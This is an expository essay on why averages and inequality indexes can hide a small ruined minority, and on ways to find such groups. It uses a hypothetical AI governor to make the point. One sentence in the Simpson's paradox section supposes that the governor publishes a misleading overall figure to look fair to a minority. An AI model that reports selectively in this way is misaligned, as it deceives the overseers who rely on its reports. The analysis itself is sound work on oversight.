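Rawls and Harsanyi made claims about what people would choose without knowing their own place in society. In the 1980s the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested this with groups of five students in Canada and the United States. The students studied four principles for distributing income: raise the lowest income as far as possible, raise the average, raise the average while guaranteeing a floor, or raise the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. Each group then discussed the principles and tried to agree unanimously on one. Afterwards the experimenters randomly assigned each student to an income class and paid them according to the principle the group had chosen, so the students didn't know their own class when they argued for a principle.

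More than three-quarters of the groups chose the average with a guaranteed floor. About one in eight chose the plain average, and hardly any chose maximin. Grzegorz Lissowski and colleagues later ran a version of the experiment in Poland, where the guaranteed floor was again the most popular choice.

This result counts against the prediction that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose maximin, and almost as much against Harsanyi's prediction. Rawls's argument from caution is weakest against the kind of mixed view the students preferred. The evidence is limited because the participants were all students and risked only small sums of money, nothing like a life at 10. The choices of a few hundred people also don't show what is just, but they do suggest that concern for the worst-off can be widespread without being absolute.

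Their favourite rule excludes any of the three outcomes in which someone falls below the floor, then selects the highest average among the rest. A floor of 20 rules out B, so C is chosen, but lowering the floor to 10 makes B the choice. The groups that chose this rule also had to agree on the floor, which they set in dollars after arguing about what a person needs to live on.

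## What inequality statistics detect and what they miss

Few governments publish a value for $\varepsilon$ or tell voters which social welfare function they use. They mostly publish inequality statistics, which measure how far apart people are, and readers must decide how much that matters. Asking an AI governor to report one of these statistics alongside the average would achieve very little as a safeguard in outcome B, where 99% of people score 55 and 1% score 10, because the usual statistics come out close to perfect equality.

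### Three indexes applied to outcome B

The Italian statistician Corrado Gini proposed the best-known index in 1912. The Gini coefficient is the average gap between all pairs of people, divided by twice the mean score $\bar{s}$:

$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\bar{s}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|s_i - s_j|$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same score and close to 1 when one person has everything. In B, two people drawn at random have a 1.98% chance of coming from different groups, whose scores are 45 points apart. The average gap between two people is therefore 0.891 points, and dividing by twice the mean (109.1) gives a Gini of about 0.008.

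The Palma ratio comes from an observation by the Chilean economist José Gabriel Palma. In most countries, the people between the poorest 40% and the richest 10% receive about half of the national income, so countries differ mainly in how the top and the bottom divide the other half. The ratio is

$$P = \frac{\text{share held by the richest 10\%}}{\text{share held by the poorest 40\%}}$$

Under perfect equality it is 10/40, or 0.25. In B it is 0.255.

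The Dutch econometrician Henri Theil borrowed his index from information theory:

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i}{\bar{s}}\ln\frac{s_i}{\bar{s}}$$

It is 0 under perfect equality and has a maximum of $\ln n$, which is about 13.8 for a million people. In B it is 0.005.

| | Everyone equal (A or C) | B | B, if the 1% fell to 0 | 10% at 10, the rest at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.080 |
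| Palma | 0.25 | 0.255 | 0.256 | 0.314 |
| Theil | 0 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.052 |

The values are small for much the same reason that the mean barely moved. When a minority with share $p$ has an average score of $\bar{s}_m$ and everyone else has one higher score, the Gini simplifies to

$$G = p\left(1 - \frac{\bar{s}_m}{\bar{s}}\right)$$

So it can never exceed $p$, however badly the minority does. The Theil index weights people by their share of all the points, so the 10,000 people in B get a combined weight of only 0.18%, which shrinks as they get poorer.

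All three indexes rank B as less equal than A, so an analyst who knew that the Gini had been zero would notice the change. But no real country starts from zero. In United Nations Development Programme figures, income Ginis run from 0.241 in Slovakia to 0.630 in South Africa, and sampling error can move a survey estimate by 0.01. If 30% of the people in the example were at 10 and the rest at 55, the Gini would be about 0.23, still lower than Slovakia's. The comparison is a little unfair, because incomes spread out much further than scores capped at 100, but it shows that the familiar range of income Ginis would be a poor guide to how unequal the scores are.

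### Transfers and anonymity

Economists judge inequality indexes partly by whether they satisfy the transfer principle, which they trace to Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. Under this principle, measured inequality should fall when a better-off person gives points to a worse-off one, provided the total stays the same and the gap between them narrows.

The Gini and the Theil index both pass this test. The Palma ratio fails it, because transfers among the poorest 40% don't change that group's share. Suppose the poorest 400,000 people in B pooled their points and divided them equally. The 10,000 would rise from 10 to 53.9, and the other 390,000 would each lose about 1.1 points. The Palma ratio would still be 0.255, so it is the same for a ruined minority as for a large group that is slightly behind. The Gini would fall from 0.008 to 0.005, and the Theil index would fall to about a hundredth of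 its former value. The Theil index is therefore the best of the three at separating the two situations.

An index that passes the test can still miss mistreatment. Suppose everyone scores 55 except a prosperous 1% who score 80, and the governor seizes the property of that 1% and closes their schools until they score 35. Each of them has lost 45 points, the same as the gap between the two groups in B, yet inequality as measured by the Gini falls from 0.0045 to 0.0036. An inequality target would not have discouraged Idi Amin from expelling Uganda's Asians in 1972, because many of them were well-off traders.

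Like the welfare measures, the indexes satisfy anonymity, so they don't depend on who has which score. This is a serious limitation for judging whether a society mistreats somebody. Consider two versions of B. In one, the 10,000 people at the bottom had accidents or rare illnesses that could have happened to anyone. In the other, they are the entire membership of a religious sect. The Gini is 0.008 in both, and no change to the formula could distinguish them without using information about who the people are.

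### Splitting the Theil index by group

The Theil index has an advantage here that the Gini lacks. If an analyst sorts people into groups that don't overlap, it splits exactly into inequality within the groups and inequality between them:

$$T = \underbrace{\sum_g v_g T_g}_{\text{within}} + \underbrace{\sum_g v_g \ln\frac{\bar{s}_g}{\bar{s}}}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $v_g$ is group $g$'s share of all the points, $T_g$ is the Theil index among its members, and $\bar{s}_g$ is their average score. (The Gini leaves an awkward remainder whenever the groups' score ranges overlap.)

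When the 10,000 people in B are the whole sect, everyone in the sect scores 10 and everyone outside it scores 55. Scores don't vary within either group, so all the inequality is between them. If bad luck had affected members and non-members at the same rate, the two groups would have the same average, and all the inequality would be within them. Total inequality is 0.0051 in both cases.

| The 10,000 ruined people are | Within | Between | Share between groups |
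|---|---|---|---|
| spread evenly across the sect and everyone else | 0.0051 | 0 | 0% |
| the whole of a sect of 10,000 | 0 | 0.0051 | 100% |
| half of a sect of 20,000 | 0.0031 | 0.0019 | 38% |
| 5% of a category of 200,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0001 | 3% |

The split solves the anonymity problem only if someone has recorded the right groups. In the bottom row, the statistics office puts the sect in a single category, "religious minorities", of which it is a small part. The between-group share is then 3%, which most readers would take as evidence that religion hardly matters. A low between-group share is therefore weak evidence of fair treatment. A high share is still a good reason to investigate.

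### Horizontal inequality

The development economist Frances Stewart, whose work since about 2000 made the idea widely known, uses "horizontal inequality" to mean inequality between culturally defined groups, such as ethnic, religious or racial ones. She contrasts it with vertical inequality, the more familiar inequality among individuals or households ranked from poor to rich. Besides income, her definition covers access to schools and clinics, political power (who gets cabinet seats or army commands), and cultural status, such as whose language the state uses.

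Stewart mainly argues that horizontal inequality makes violent conflict more likely, especially when the same group is behind both economically and politically. She supports this by comparing countries. In Malaysia, for example, the government responded to deadly riots in 1969 with a long programme to narrow the economic gap between Malays and Chinese, and violence on that scale did not return.

Later statistical work mostly supports her view. In the early 2000s, studies by James Fearon and David Laitin and by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler found that a country's income Gini was a poor predictor of civil war. Gudrun Østby then used household surveys from 36 developing countries to measure gaps between ethnic groups. She found that conflict was more common where the social gaps between groups were large, but found no such link for inequality between individuals. Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues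 combined maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of local economic output. Groups much poorer or much richer than their country's average fought more often.

This is good evidence that the Gini leaves out something important. The evidence is less useful for finding mistreated minorities, because a group needs many members to rebel. A sect of 10,000 in a country of a million is unlikely to start a civil war however badly it is treated, and a governor with effective police could stop much larger groups from rebelling. The studies are also observational, so a third factor, such as a weak state, might cause both the gaps and the wars.

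### The inequality-adjusted Human Development Index

UNDP's Human Development Index (HDI) is probably the best-known alternative to GDP. It rescales life expectancy, years of schooling and national income per head to run from 0 to 1, then takes the geometric mean of the three. All three inputs describe the country as a whole.

The inequality-adjusted version, the IHDI, lowers each part according to how unequally people share it. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the method, which uses Atkinson's family of measures with $\varepsilon$ set to 1. For each dimension, inequality is

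$$A = 1 - \frac{\text{geometric mean}}{\text{arithmetic mean}}$$

and UNDP multiplies the dimension's index by $1 - A$. Nepal's HDI for 2023 was 0.622. Inequality was 15.0% in life expectancy, 39.8% in schooling and 31.9% in income, which brought the IHDI down to 0.437, a loss of 29.7%.

If each dimension were distributed like the scores in B, the loss would be 0.9%. The smallest loss for any country in the 2023 figures is Slovenia's 4.9%, so B would look more equal than every country in those figures. It would also still rank ahead of C.

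A second weakness of the IHDI is that no single data source covers the same people in all three dimensions. UNDP takes schooling from household surveys, income from an international database, and the spread of lifespans from life tables, which give death rates at each age. The index therefore can't show whether the people who die young are also the ones without schooling or money. One minority suffering all three deprivations would produce the same IHDI as three separate groups suffering one each. UNDP calls this the index's main disadvantage and says that many countries lack the data to fix it.

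UNDP adds a year to everybody's schooling before measuring inequality, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. This is sensible, but it makes the penalty for leaving a small group entirely without education depend partly on an arbitrary number.

The IHDI works much better when deprivation is widespread. Mongolia and South Africa had almost the same HDI in 2023, 0.747 and 0.741. Adjusting for inequality lowered Mongolia to 0.647 and South Africa to 0.476, which put South Africa 29 places lower in the ranking. Most of South Africa's loss came from income, where measured inequality was 59.9%. The poorest 40% of South Africans received 7.2% of income and the richest tenth received 50.5%, a Palma ratio of about 7. But the IHDI doesn't include race, so a reader would need to know about apartheid to guess who was at the bottom.

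### The World Bank's measures

For years the World Bank tracked "shared prosperity" through the income growth of the poorest 40% of each country. Analysts calculate this growth rate from household surveys of income or consumption and compare it with growth in the average. In the move from A to B, the poorest 40% would gain 7.75%, against 9.1% for the whole country. The poor would seem to be doing well but lagging a little.

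The World Bank's *Shared prosperity constitutes both income growth and inequality reduction* acknowledges that the shared prosperity measure ignores inequality within the poorest 40% and gives more weight to the richer people in that group than to the poorer ones. A 10% raise for someone with an income of 55 adds 5.5 to the group's total, while the same raise for someone with an income of 10 adds 1.

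The Bank now uses the Prosperity Gap, the average factor by which people's incomes would have to be multiplied to reach a standard of $28 a day:

$$PG = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{28}{y_i}$$

where $y_i$ is person $i$'s daily income. Someone on $14 has a gap of 2 and someone on $7 has a gap of 4, so halving a person's income doubles their weight. The standard was originally $25 in older prices, which the World Bank's *Global Prosperity Gap* describes as close to a typical person's income in a country that is just reaching high-income status. By this measure the world's gap fell from almost 13 in 1981 to 4.5 in 2026. Most of the progress is old, since, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), the gap has narrowed by barely 1% a year since 2013.

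The Prosperity Gap is a clear improvement, but it still ranks B first. If the wellbeing scores were dollars a day, the gap would be 0.560 in A, 0.532 in B and 0.538 in C, where lower is better. The gap averages the reciprocals of incomes, so it must give the same ranking as Atkinson's equivalent score at $\varepsilon = 2$, which also puts B ahead of C. The margin is small, however. The 1% account for about 5% of B's total gap, and if they had $8 a day instead of $10, C would rank first.

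The Bank also counts economies with high inequality, meaning a Gini above 0.40, and people living on less than $3 a day. In 2026, 811 million people, about one in ten, lived below that poverty line. Both counts would miss the people in B, because their country has a tiny Gini and each of them would have more than three times the poverty line.

### Counting deprivations household by household

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) comes from UNDP and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), a research centre. Its method, designed by the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster, counts how many things each household lacks, then counts the households that lack too many.

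Surveyors record ten possible deprivations. Two concern health (an undernourished member, a child who died in the past five years) and two concern education (nobody with six years of schooling, a child out of school). These four each have a weight of 1/6. The other six, with a weight of 1/18 each, concern electricity, sanitation, drinking water, housing, cooking fuel and basic possessions. If the weights of a household's deprivations add up to at least 1/3, everyone in it counts as poor.

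UNDP's *Technical note. Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025) works through some invented households. In a family of five, one member is undernourished. The family has no electricity, no adequate toilet and no safe water nearby, and it cooks with wood or a similar fuel. Its score is

$$\frac{1}{6} + 4 \times \frac{1}{18} = \frac{7}{18} \approx 38.9\%$$

so all five people are poor. Another family has lost a child and cooks with the same kind of fuel, but lacks nothing else on the list. It scores 22.2%, which makes its four members "vulnerable" but not poor. Many people would find that verdict hard to accept, and it follows from having any cutoff at all.

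Across the whole population, the index multiplies the share of people who are poor, $H$, by their average deprivation score, $A$:

$$MPI = H \times A$$

The second factor corrects a fault of simple headcounts. If a poor family loses its water supply, $H$ stays the same, but $A$ rises.

UNDP's Multidimensional Poverty Index would come closest of the official measures to revealing the harmed group in B. If a score of 10 meant lacking half of the weighted items, the index would be only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, as small as the Theil index. But UNDP also publishes the number of poor people, which would rise from zero in A to 10,000 in B. Gains for the other 990,000 could not offset that increase, because the method does not count how well off people are once they are not poor.

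The global Multidimensional Poverty Index detects a harm only if it is on the index's list of deprivations. A family whose father is in prison for his beliefs can have electricity, a toilet and children in school, and its score may be zero. The index also pools the members of each household, and OPHI (2024) acknowledges that this does not reveal disparities within households. If a son has finished six years of school and his sister never went, neither counts as deprived in years of schooling. And because the index doesn't use nutrition data for people aged 70 or over, a couple in their seventies living alone counts as adequately nourished even if they are starving.

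### When the average and the count moved apart

In 2026 the global HDI showed a slight improvement, while the MPI counted more poor people than before. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) reported that the global HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, the slowest rise since the index began, apart from the pandemic years. Two months earlier, UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) had counted 1.2 billion poor people among the 6.3 billion in 108 countries, or 18.9%. According to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026), that was 51.5 million more than in the previous update, and the first increase in the index's history.

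Population growth can't explain the whole increase, since the previous update also covered about 6.3 billion people. Some of the increase may reflect better information rather than new hardship in 2025. The count relies on surveys from different years, and the 2026 update added new ones from 13 countries, so a change can appear in the count several years after it happened. The HDI also covers rich countries that the MPI leaves out. Even so, a reader who followed only the average would have concluded that progress had slowed, without learning that the number of people in severe hardship might be growing.

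The count depends on household surveys that can lose their funding. In *Flying blind*, Alkire warns about the cuts to American foreign aid that halted the Demographic and Health Surveys, a programme that sends trained teams into people's homes. Those surveys covered 763 million of the people the index counted as poor, about 70% of the total. She argues that big data can't replace them, because only a household survey shows which deprivations the same family has at the same time.

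The MPI also shows more about who is poor than the HDI does. More than half of the 1.2 billion are children, and 83% live in rural areas. But the standard breakdowns for the 2025 edition, listed in *Global MPI Methodological Note* (Alkire, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), are by age, region, urban or rural area, and sex of the household head. If the 10,000 people in B were a sect with members in every district, the national count would include them, but no row in those tables would show that they shared a religion.

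## Breaking the figures down by group

If UNDP's poverty tables had a row for each religion, the ruined sect in outcome B would be easy to find, with an average of 10 against 55 for everyone else. Statisticians call this disaggregation, which means reporting a figure separately for each group. It is the obvious remedy for dilution, because other people's gains don't count toward a group's own average.

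Breaking the figures down by group is probably the most useful single thing to demand of an AI governor. But someone first has to think of listing a group separately, and a small group may contain too few people for its figures to be reliable or safe to publish.

### Choosing the groups

Suppose the country of 1,000,000 people has two ethnic groups and two regions, and officials publish the average score for each ethnicity and each region. The table gives the average score in each cell, with the number of people in brackets.

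| | Coast | Hills | Both regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 54.4 (810,000) | 60 (90,000) | 55 |
| Minority | 60 (90,000) | 10 (10,000) | 55 |
| Both ethnicities | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Every average the officials publish is 55, although 10,000 people are at 10. Their low scores don't show in either breakdown because the minority on the coast and the majority in the hills happen to score high enough to offset them.

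Exact cancellation like this would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation is common. If everyone outside the harmed cell had 55, as in B, the minority and the hills would each average 50.5. Readers would see two gaps of 4.5 points instead of one gap of 45, and might mistake them for ordinary regional poverty.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named the problem after the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party. It gives the example of a classifier, a program that sorts people into yes and no, which accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, the classifier accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but no black women. Kearns and colleagues found similar, less extreme patterns when they applied standard methods to real data, so the problem can arise without anyone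 intending it.

One response is to publish figures for every combination of attributes. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 possible groups in Europe from three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, without including age. In a country of a million, that is an average of 386 people per group. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) adds that there is no clear point at which to stop subdividing. In practice, whoever runs the evaluation decides where to stop, and Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, describe such choices as ad hoc.

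Splitting the figures can also reverse a comparison, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Here the numbers in brackets are the share of each ethnic group that lives in each place.

| | City | Countryside | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70 (30%) | 40 (70%) | 49 |
| Minority | 60 (90%) | 30 (10%) | 57 |

The minority is 8 points ahead overall but 10 points behind in both places. It leads overall only because most of its members live in the city, where both groups do better. A governor could publish the right-hand column as evidence that it favours the minority.

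The finer breakdown isn't always the right one, though. For autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Yet most individual departments showed no bias against women, who had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. This largely cleared the admissions committees, but it didn't show whether something earlier had steered women away from the departments with more places, because comparisons within departments leave out any steering between them. Similarly, if the governor had forced most of the majority out of the city, the overall gap of 8 points would be the better measure of what it had done to them.

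### How many people a survey reaches

A random survey of 1,000 people reaches about 10 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. For a group of 0.1% it reaches one on average, and the chance that it reaches none is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

The standard error of a group's average depends on how many of its members answered, $n_g$, and on how widely scores vary within the group, $\sigma$:

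$$SE = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

If scores typically vary by 20 points, ten respondents give a standard error of 6.3, or a margin of about 12 points either way. That is precise enough to detect the harm in B, where the gap of 45 points is about seven standard errors. An ordinary survey of 1,000 could therefore reveal the harm to the sect, as long as it included a question about religion.

Milder harm is much harder to detect. Suppose a statistician compares the group with a known national average, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a true shortfall of $h$ points. The number of members to interview is roughly

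$$n_g \approx \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{h}\right)^2$$

| True shortfall | Members needed | Whole survey, if the group is 1% | Whole survey, if the group is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 2 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 10 points | 32 | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| 5 points | 126 | 12,600 | 126,000 |
| 2 points | 784 | 78,400 | 784,000 |

The first row is optimistic, because you can't tell from two people how much scores vary. A statistics office can avoid the enormous totals by deliberately interviewing extra members of the group, so that only the second column matters. To do that, it needs a sampling frame (the list or map from which a survey draws its respondents) that shows where those members are.

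With so few people, the verdict can depend on who has the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues illustrate this with a program that should be right for at least 70% of each group. An optimist presumes the program meets this standard until the data show otherwise, while a pessimist presumes it doesn't. Given 1,000 cases from a group, even the optimist would object to accuracy below 67%. With ten cases, the same formula gives a minimum of five correct decisions for the optimist and nine for the pessimist.

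Himmelreich and colleagues worry that the optimist's rule could reward an organisation for not collecting data on a group, because a group with little data rarely fails the test. When they tried the rule on standard datasets, the optimist's score mostly rose as they added data, which is reassuring. But their programs also learned from the extra data and so served the group better. Surveying a minority doesn't improve its clinics, so the worry seems more serious for a government than for the programs they tested.

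Some rules deal with the uncertainty by relaxing the standard for small groups. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its share of the population and tolerate any product below a set limit. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that with a limit of 0.01, a group smaller than 1% of the population has essentially no protection, however badly the program treats it. This is the same product, $p \times h$, that made a catastrophe barely change the mean. Kearns and colleagues have a good statistical reason for the weighting, since nobody can estimate a gap reliably from almost no data. Even so, "we can't tell" would be a more accurate verdict than "fair". *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) does better by keeping the standard fixed and calculating a valid range of uncertainty for each small group.

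### Testing thousands of groups

Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. If an auditor tests 100 groups that are all doing as well as everyone else, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, about five will look mistreated by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 99.4%. With 2,592 such groups, there would be about 130 false alarms, and an official could dismiss a real case as one of them.

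The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. For 2,592 groups, that allows each test a risk of about 0.002%. Detecting a 5-point shortfall then takes about 420 members of the group instead of 126, so the correction reduces false alarms about the governor but makes real shortfalls in small groups harder to detect.

A less severe method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed in 1995, limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. For each of $m$ groups the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing were wrong. The auditor ranks these from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

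$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and flags the first $k$ groups. With $q$ at 10%, about one flagged group in ten, at most, should be a false alarm on average. This seems the better choice when a flag only leads to a visit by an inspector, because a wasted visit costs little compared with a missed disaster.

### Protecting privacy

A census that counts everyone has no sampling error, but its tables can expose private information. If a village has one family of a certain religion, a table of income by village and religion gives that family's income. Statistics offices often withhold any cell with fewer than some minimum number of people, along with a few other cells so that readers can't work out the missing number by subtraction. The smallest groups are therefore the most likely to be left out of the tables.

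Another option is to add random noise to the figures. The US Census Bureau did this in 2020 using a version of differential privacy, which Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, describe informally as a guarantee that changing one person's data won't change the distribution of results by much. In its simplest form, for any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one person, and any set $S$ of possible results,

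$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\kappa}\,\Pr[M(x') \in S]$$

where $M$ is the randomised procedure and a smaller $\kappa$ gives stronger protection. Hiding one person in a simple count takes the same amount of noise whether the group has ten members or ten million. An error of five people is 0.05% of a group of 10,000 and half of a group of ten.

The effect in 2020 was modest for most purposes. In 2024 a team including the political scientists Christopher Kenny and Kosuke Imai found that the new system and the older practice of swapping some households' records were similarly accurate, with errors generally no larger than those from other sources in a census. But the errors could be relatively substantial in places with few people. Before the Bureau's later adjustments, the noisy counts were too inaccurate to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. So the noise would hardly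 affect the national total for a minority of 10,000, but it could seriously distort the count of a few families in one town.

Defenders of the noise reply that the danger to individuals is real. The Bureau's own researchers reconstructed individual records from the published tables of the 2010 census, matched them to commercial data, and said they had correctly identified about 52 million people, or 17% of the population. The demographer Steven Ruggles disputed how much better this was than guesswork. Still, people who are unusual for their neighbourhood are the easiest to identify, so members of small minorities have the most to lose from exposure as well as from noise. If they fear exposure, they may not answer the census at all.

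Banning the noise doesn't necessarily make small groups easier to see, because an office barred from adding noise to a small group's figures can still withhold them. In June 2026, a Trump administration order barred the Census Bureau from using noise, as *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, 2026) reported. Officials later conceded that the rule would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warned that figures on race and ethnicity could be among the losses.

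These limits apply to what a government publishes. An AI governor would keep the exact records, so privacy would be a poor excuse for failing to notice a harmed group. Jacobsen and Kohli show that an administrator can even direct aid to particular people while protecting their privacy from others, by telling each person only their own result. They also show that the resulting loss of efficiency becomes negligible in large populations. Privacy is a bigger obstacle for outsiders who want to check the governor's account. Giving vetted auditors secure access to the exact records would help, provided the governor didn't choose the auditors.

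### Searching for groups that nobody named

An auditor can use a program to find groups instead of choosing them beforehand. In the method of Kearns and colleagues, the auditor has each person's protected attributes, such as race and sex, and the decision that person received. The auditor then trains a program to predict the decisions from the attributes alone. If the decisions are unrelated to the attributes, the program can't do better than always predicting the most common decision. If it does better, the rule it learned, or the opposite of that rule, describes a group that the decisions favour or disfavour.

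"Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering" proves that, under standard assumptions, no fast method is guaranteed to find every group that a classifier treats unfairly. Ordinary learning methods often work anyway, and the paper uses them to audit and train classifiers on a real dataset with 18 protected attributes. The search has to be limited to groups that an auditor can describe beforehand, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of "people it got wrong". Similarly, every country has a group of people with the lowest scores, so finding that group isn't evidence that an AI governor treats it unfairly.

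Subset scanning searches more widely. In 2016 Zhe Zhang and Daniel Neill proposed searching all possible combinations of attributes for the group whose results differ most from a model's predictions. Kearns and colleagues object that such a broad search creates a severe problem with false alarms. A common safeguard is to run the same search on simulated data in which no group is mistreated and see how extreme the worst group looks by chance.

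A related idea, multicalibration, comes from Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. Among the people to whom a lender's model gives a 30% chance of repaying a loan, about 30% should repay, and this should hold within every group that a chosen family of rules can pick out. Their example is a lender that gives everybody in a poor community the same low probability. The prediction is right for the community on average, but it is unfair to the reliable borrowers in it. A multicalibrated model must distinguish them if the data allow it. The guarantee covers only groups above a minimum size, however. In their simplest estimate, the amount of data that suffices grows with the sixth power of one over that size, so protecting groups a tenth as large could take a million times as much data. (They also give a more economical method.)

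*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of multicalibration that runs on hundreds of models at Meta. Engineers often struggle to define the groups they want to protect, so MCGrad needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It uses decision trees to find combinations of those features for which the predictions are wrong, corrects them, and repeats this until the corrections stop improving predictions on data it hasn't trained on. It significantly outperformed a standard correction in 24 of 27 live tests. To avoid learning from noise, it limits how finely the trees can divide people, so the smallest groups probably benefit least.

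Another problem with using multicalibration to judge a governor is that it measures how accurate predictions are, not how well people are treated. A model that correctly predicted a score of 10 for every member of the ruined sect would be perfectly calibrated, but its predictions would mainly be useful as evidence that the governor knew how badly off they were.

None of these searches can find a group that the recorded attributes don't distinguish, a problem known as hidden stratification. In 2020 the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a program that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, which treats the condition. It scored 0.77 for patients without a drain, who most needed the diagnosis. The data had no label for drains, so someone with medical training had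 to look at the images and add one. A governor's health statistics could have the same defect if they combined patients it had already treated with those still waiting.

### Combining the groups into one score

An auditor with results for hundreds of groups will be tempted to combine them into a single fairness score, which can hide the worst-off just as a population average does. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a score depends heavily on how the gaps between groups are combined. In a simplified version of its example, one program has success rates of 90%, 90%, 90% and 10% for four groups, and a second has rates of 90%, 63%, 37% and 10%. The largest gap is 80 points for both. If the score is the share of pairs of groups that differ by more than 20 points, the first program looks fairer, because three of its six pairs do, compared with all six for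 the second. If the limit is 60 points, the second looks fairer, because only one of its pairs exceeds the limit, compared with three for the first.

This also happens with real data. Monnier and colleagues trained seven models on a standard set of US income records and compared ten groups defined by sex and race. Each model ranked as the fairest under at least one scoring method. One model ranked as the fairest when scored by its largest gap, but as the most biased under every method that counted gaps over a limit. In simulations, the methods disagreed more with eight groups than with four.

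When one group does far worse than the rest, as in B, Monnier and colleagues recommend either counting only large gaps or reporting the largest deviation from the average. The second seems safer when there are many groups. If one group out of 100 is ruined, it is in only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so only 2% of pairs have a large gap. The largest deviation doesn't shrink this way, and an auditor can publish it with the group's name. Small samples sometimes produce a large deviation by chance, so the reported figure needs a margin of error.

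### When badly served people leave

Breakdowns by group describe the people who are still in the data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when a system learns from its users and those it serves badly stop using it. In each round, a group's expected size $\lambda_k$ depends on how many members stay and how many new ones arrive:

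$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the group's error rate, $\nu$ is the share of users who stay at that error rate, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers.

Suppose users leave in proportion to the errors they experience, so that $\nu = 1 - R$, and the error rates stay fixed. Each group then settles at a size of $b_k / R_k$. If two groups each start with 1,000 users and gain 1,000 more every round, the one with a 10% error rate grows to 10,000, and the one with a 50% error rate grows to only 2,000. The second group's share of users falls from half to a sixth. The average error rate across all users falls from 30% to 16.7%, although the system hasn't improved for anybody.

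In reality the errors would change over time, because a system that minimises its average error gives less weight to a group as its share falls. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations, two groups started with equal numbers and similar, high accuracy. Random variation made one group slightly smaller, the system then fitted the larger group slightly better, and after 500 rounds almost nobody was left in the smaller group.

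Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, needs no group labels. It trains the system for the least favourable mix of users within a certain distance of the actual mix, and the designer sets that distance by choosing the smallest share of the population to protect. In practice this means minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(\text{loss} - \eta\big)_+^2\right]$$

The method ignores users whose loss is below the cutoff $\eta$ and weights the rest by the square of the amount by which their loss exceeds it. This resembles following the worst-off fraction of a population, and it also requires someone to guess how large the harmed group is. In the simulation, it kept the worst-served group's accuracy at about 80%.

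Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the robust method on an autocomplete program for tweets. About 1,000 online workers retyped tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English, with suggestions from differently trained versions of the program, and said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate results over time. With the robust method, median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the program rose from 70% to 85%. Results for the Standard American English tweets fell only slightly. This is fairly weak evidence about real users, because the workers were assigned a dialect whether or not they spoke it, and nobody observed them leaving. The language models, which predicted each word from the one before, are also long obsolete.

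Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using the method for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions, because the highest losses may fall on people outside the groups known to suffer discrimination, or may come from errors in the data or people gaming the system. But the feedback loop that the method was meant to prevent doesn't depend on the details of the model. Citizens can't leave a country as easily as users can abandon a keyboard, but they can stop visiting a clinic that treats them badly, which will raise the average satisfaction of its remaining patients.

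## People missing from the data

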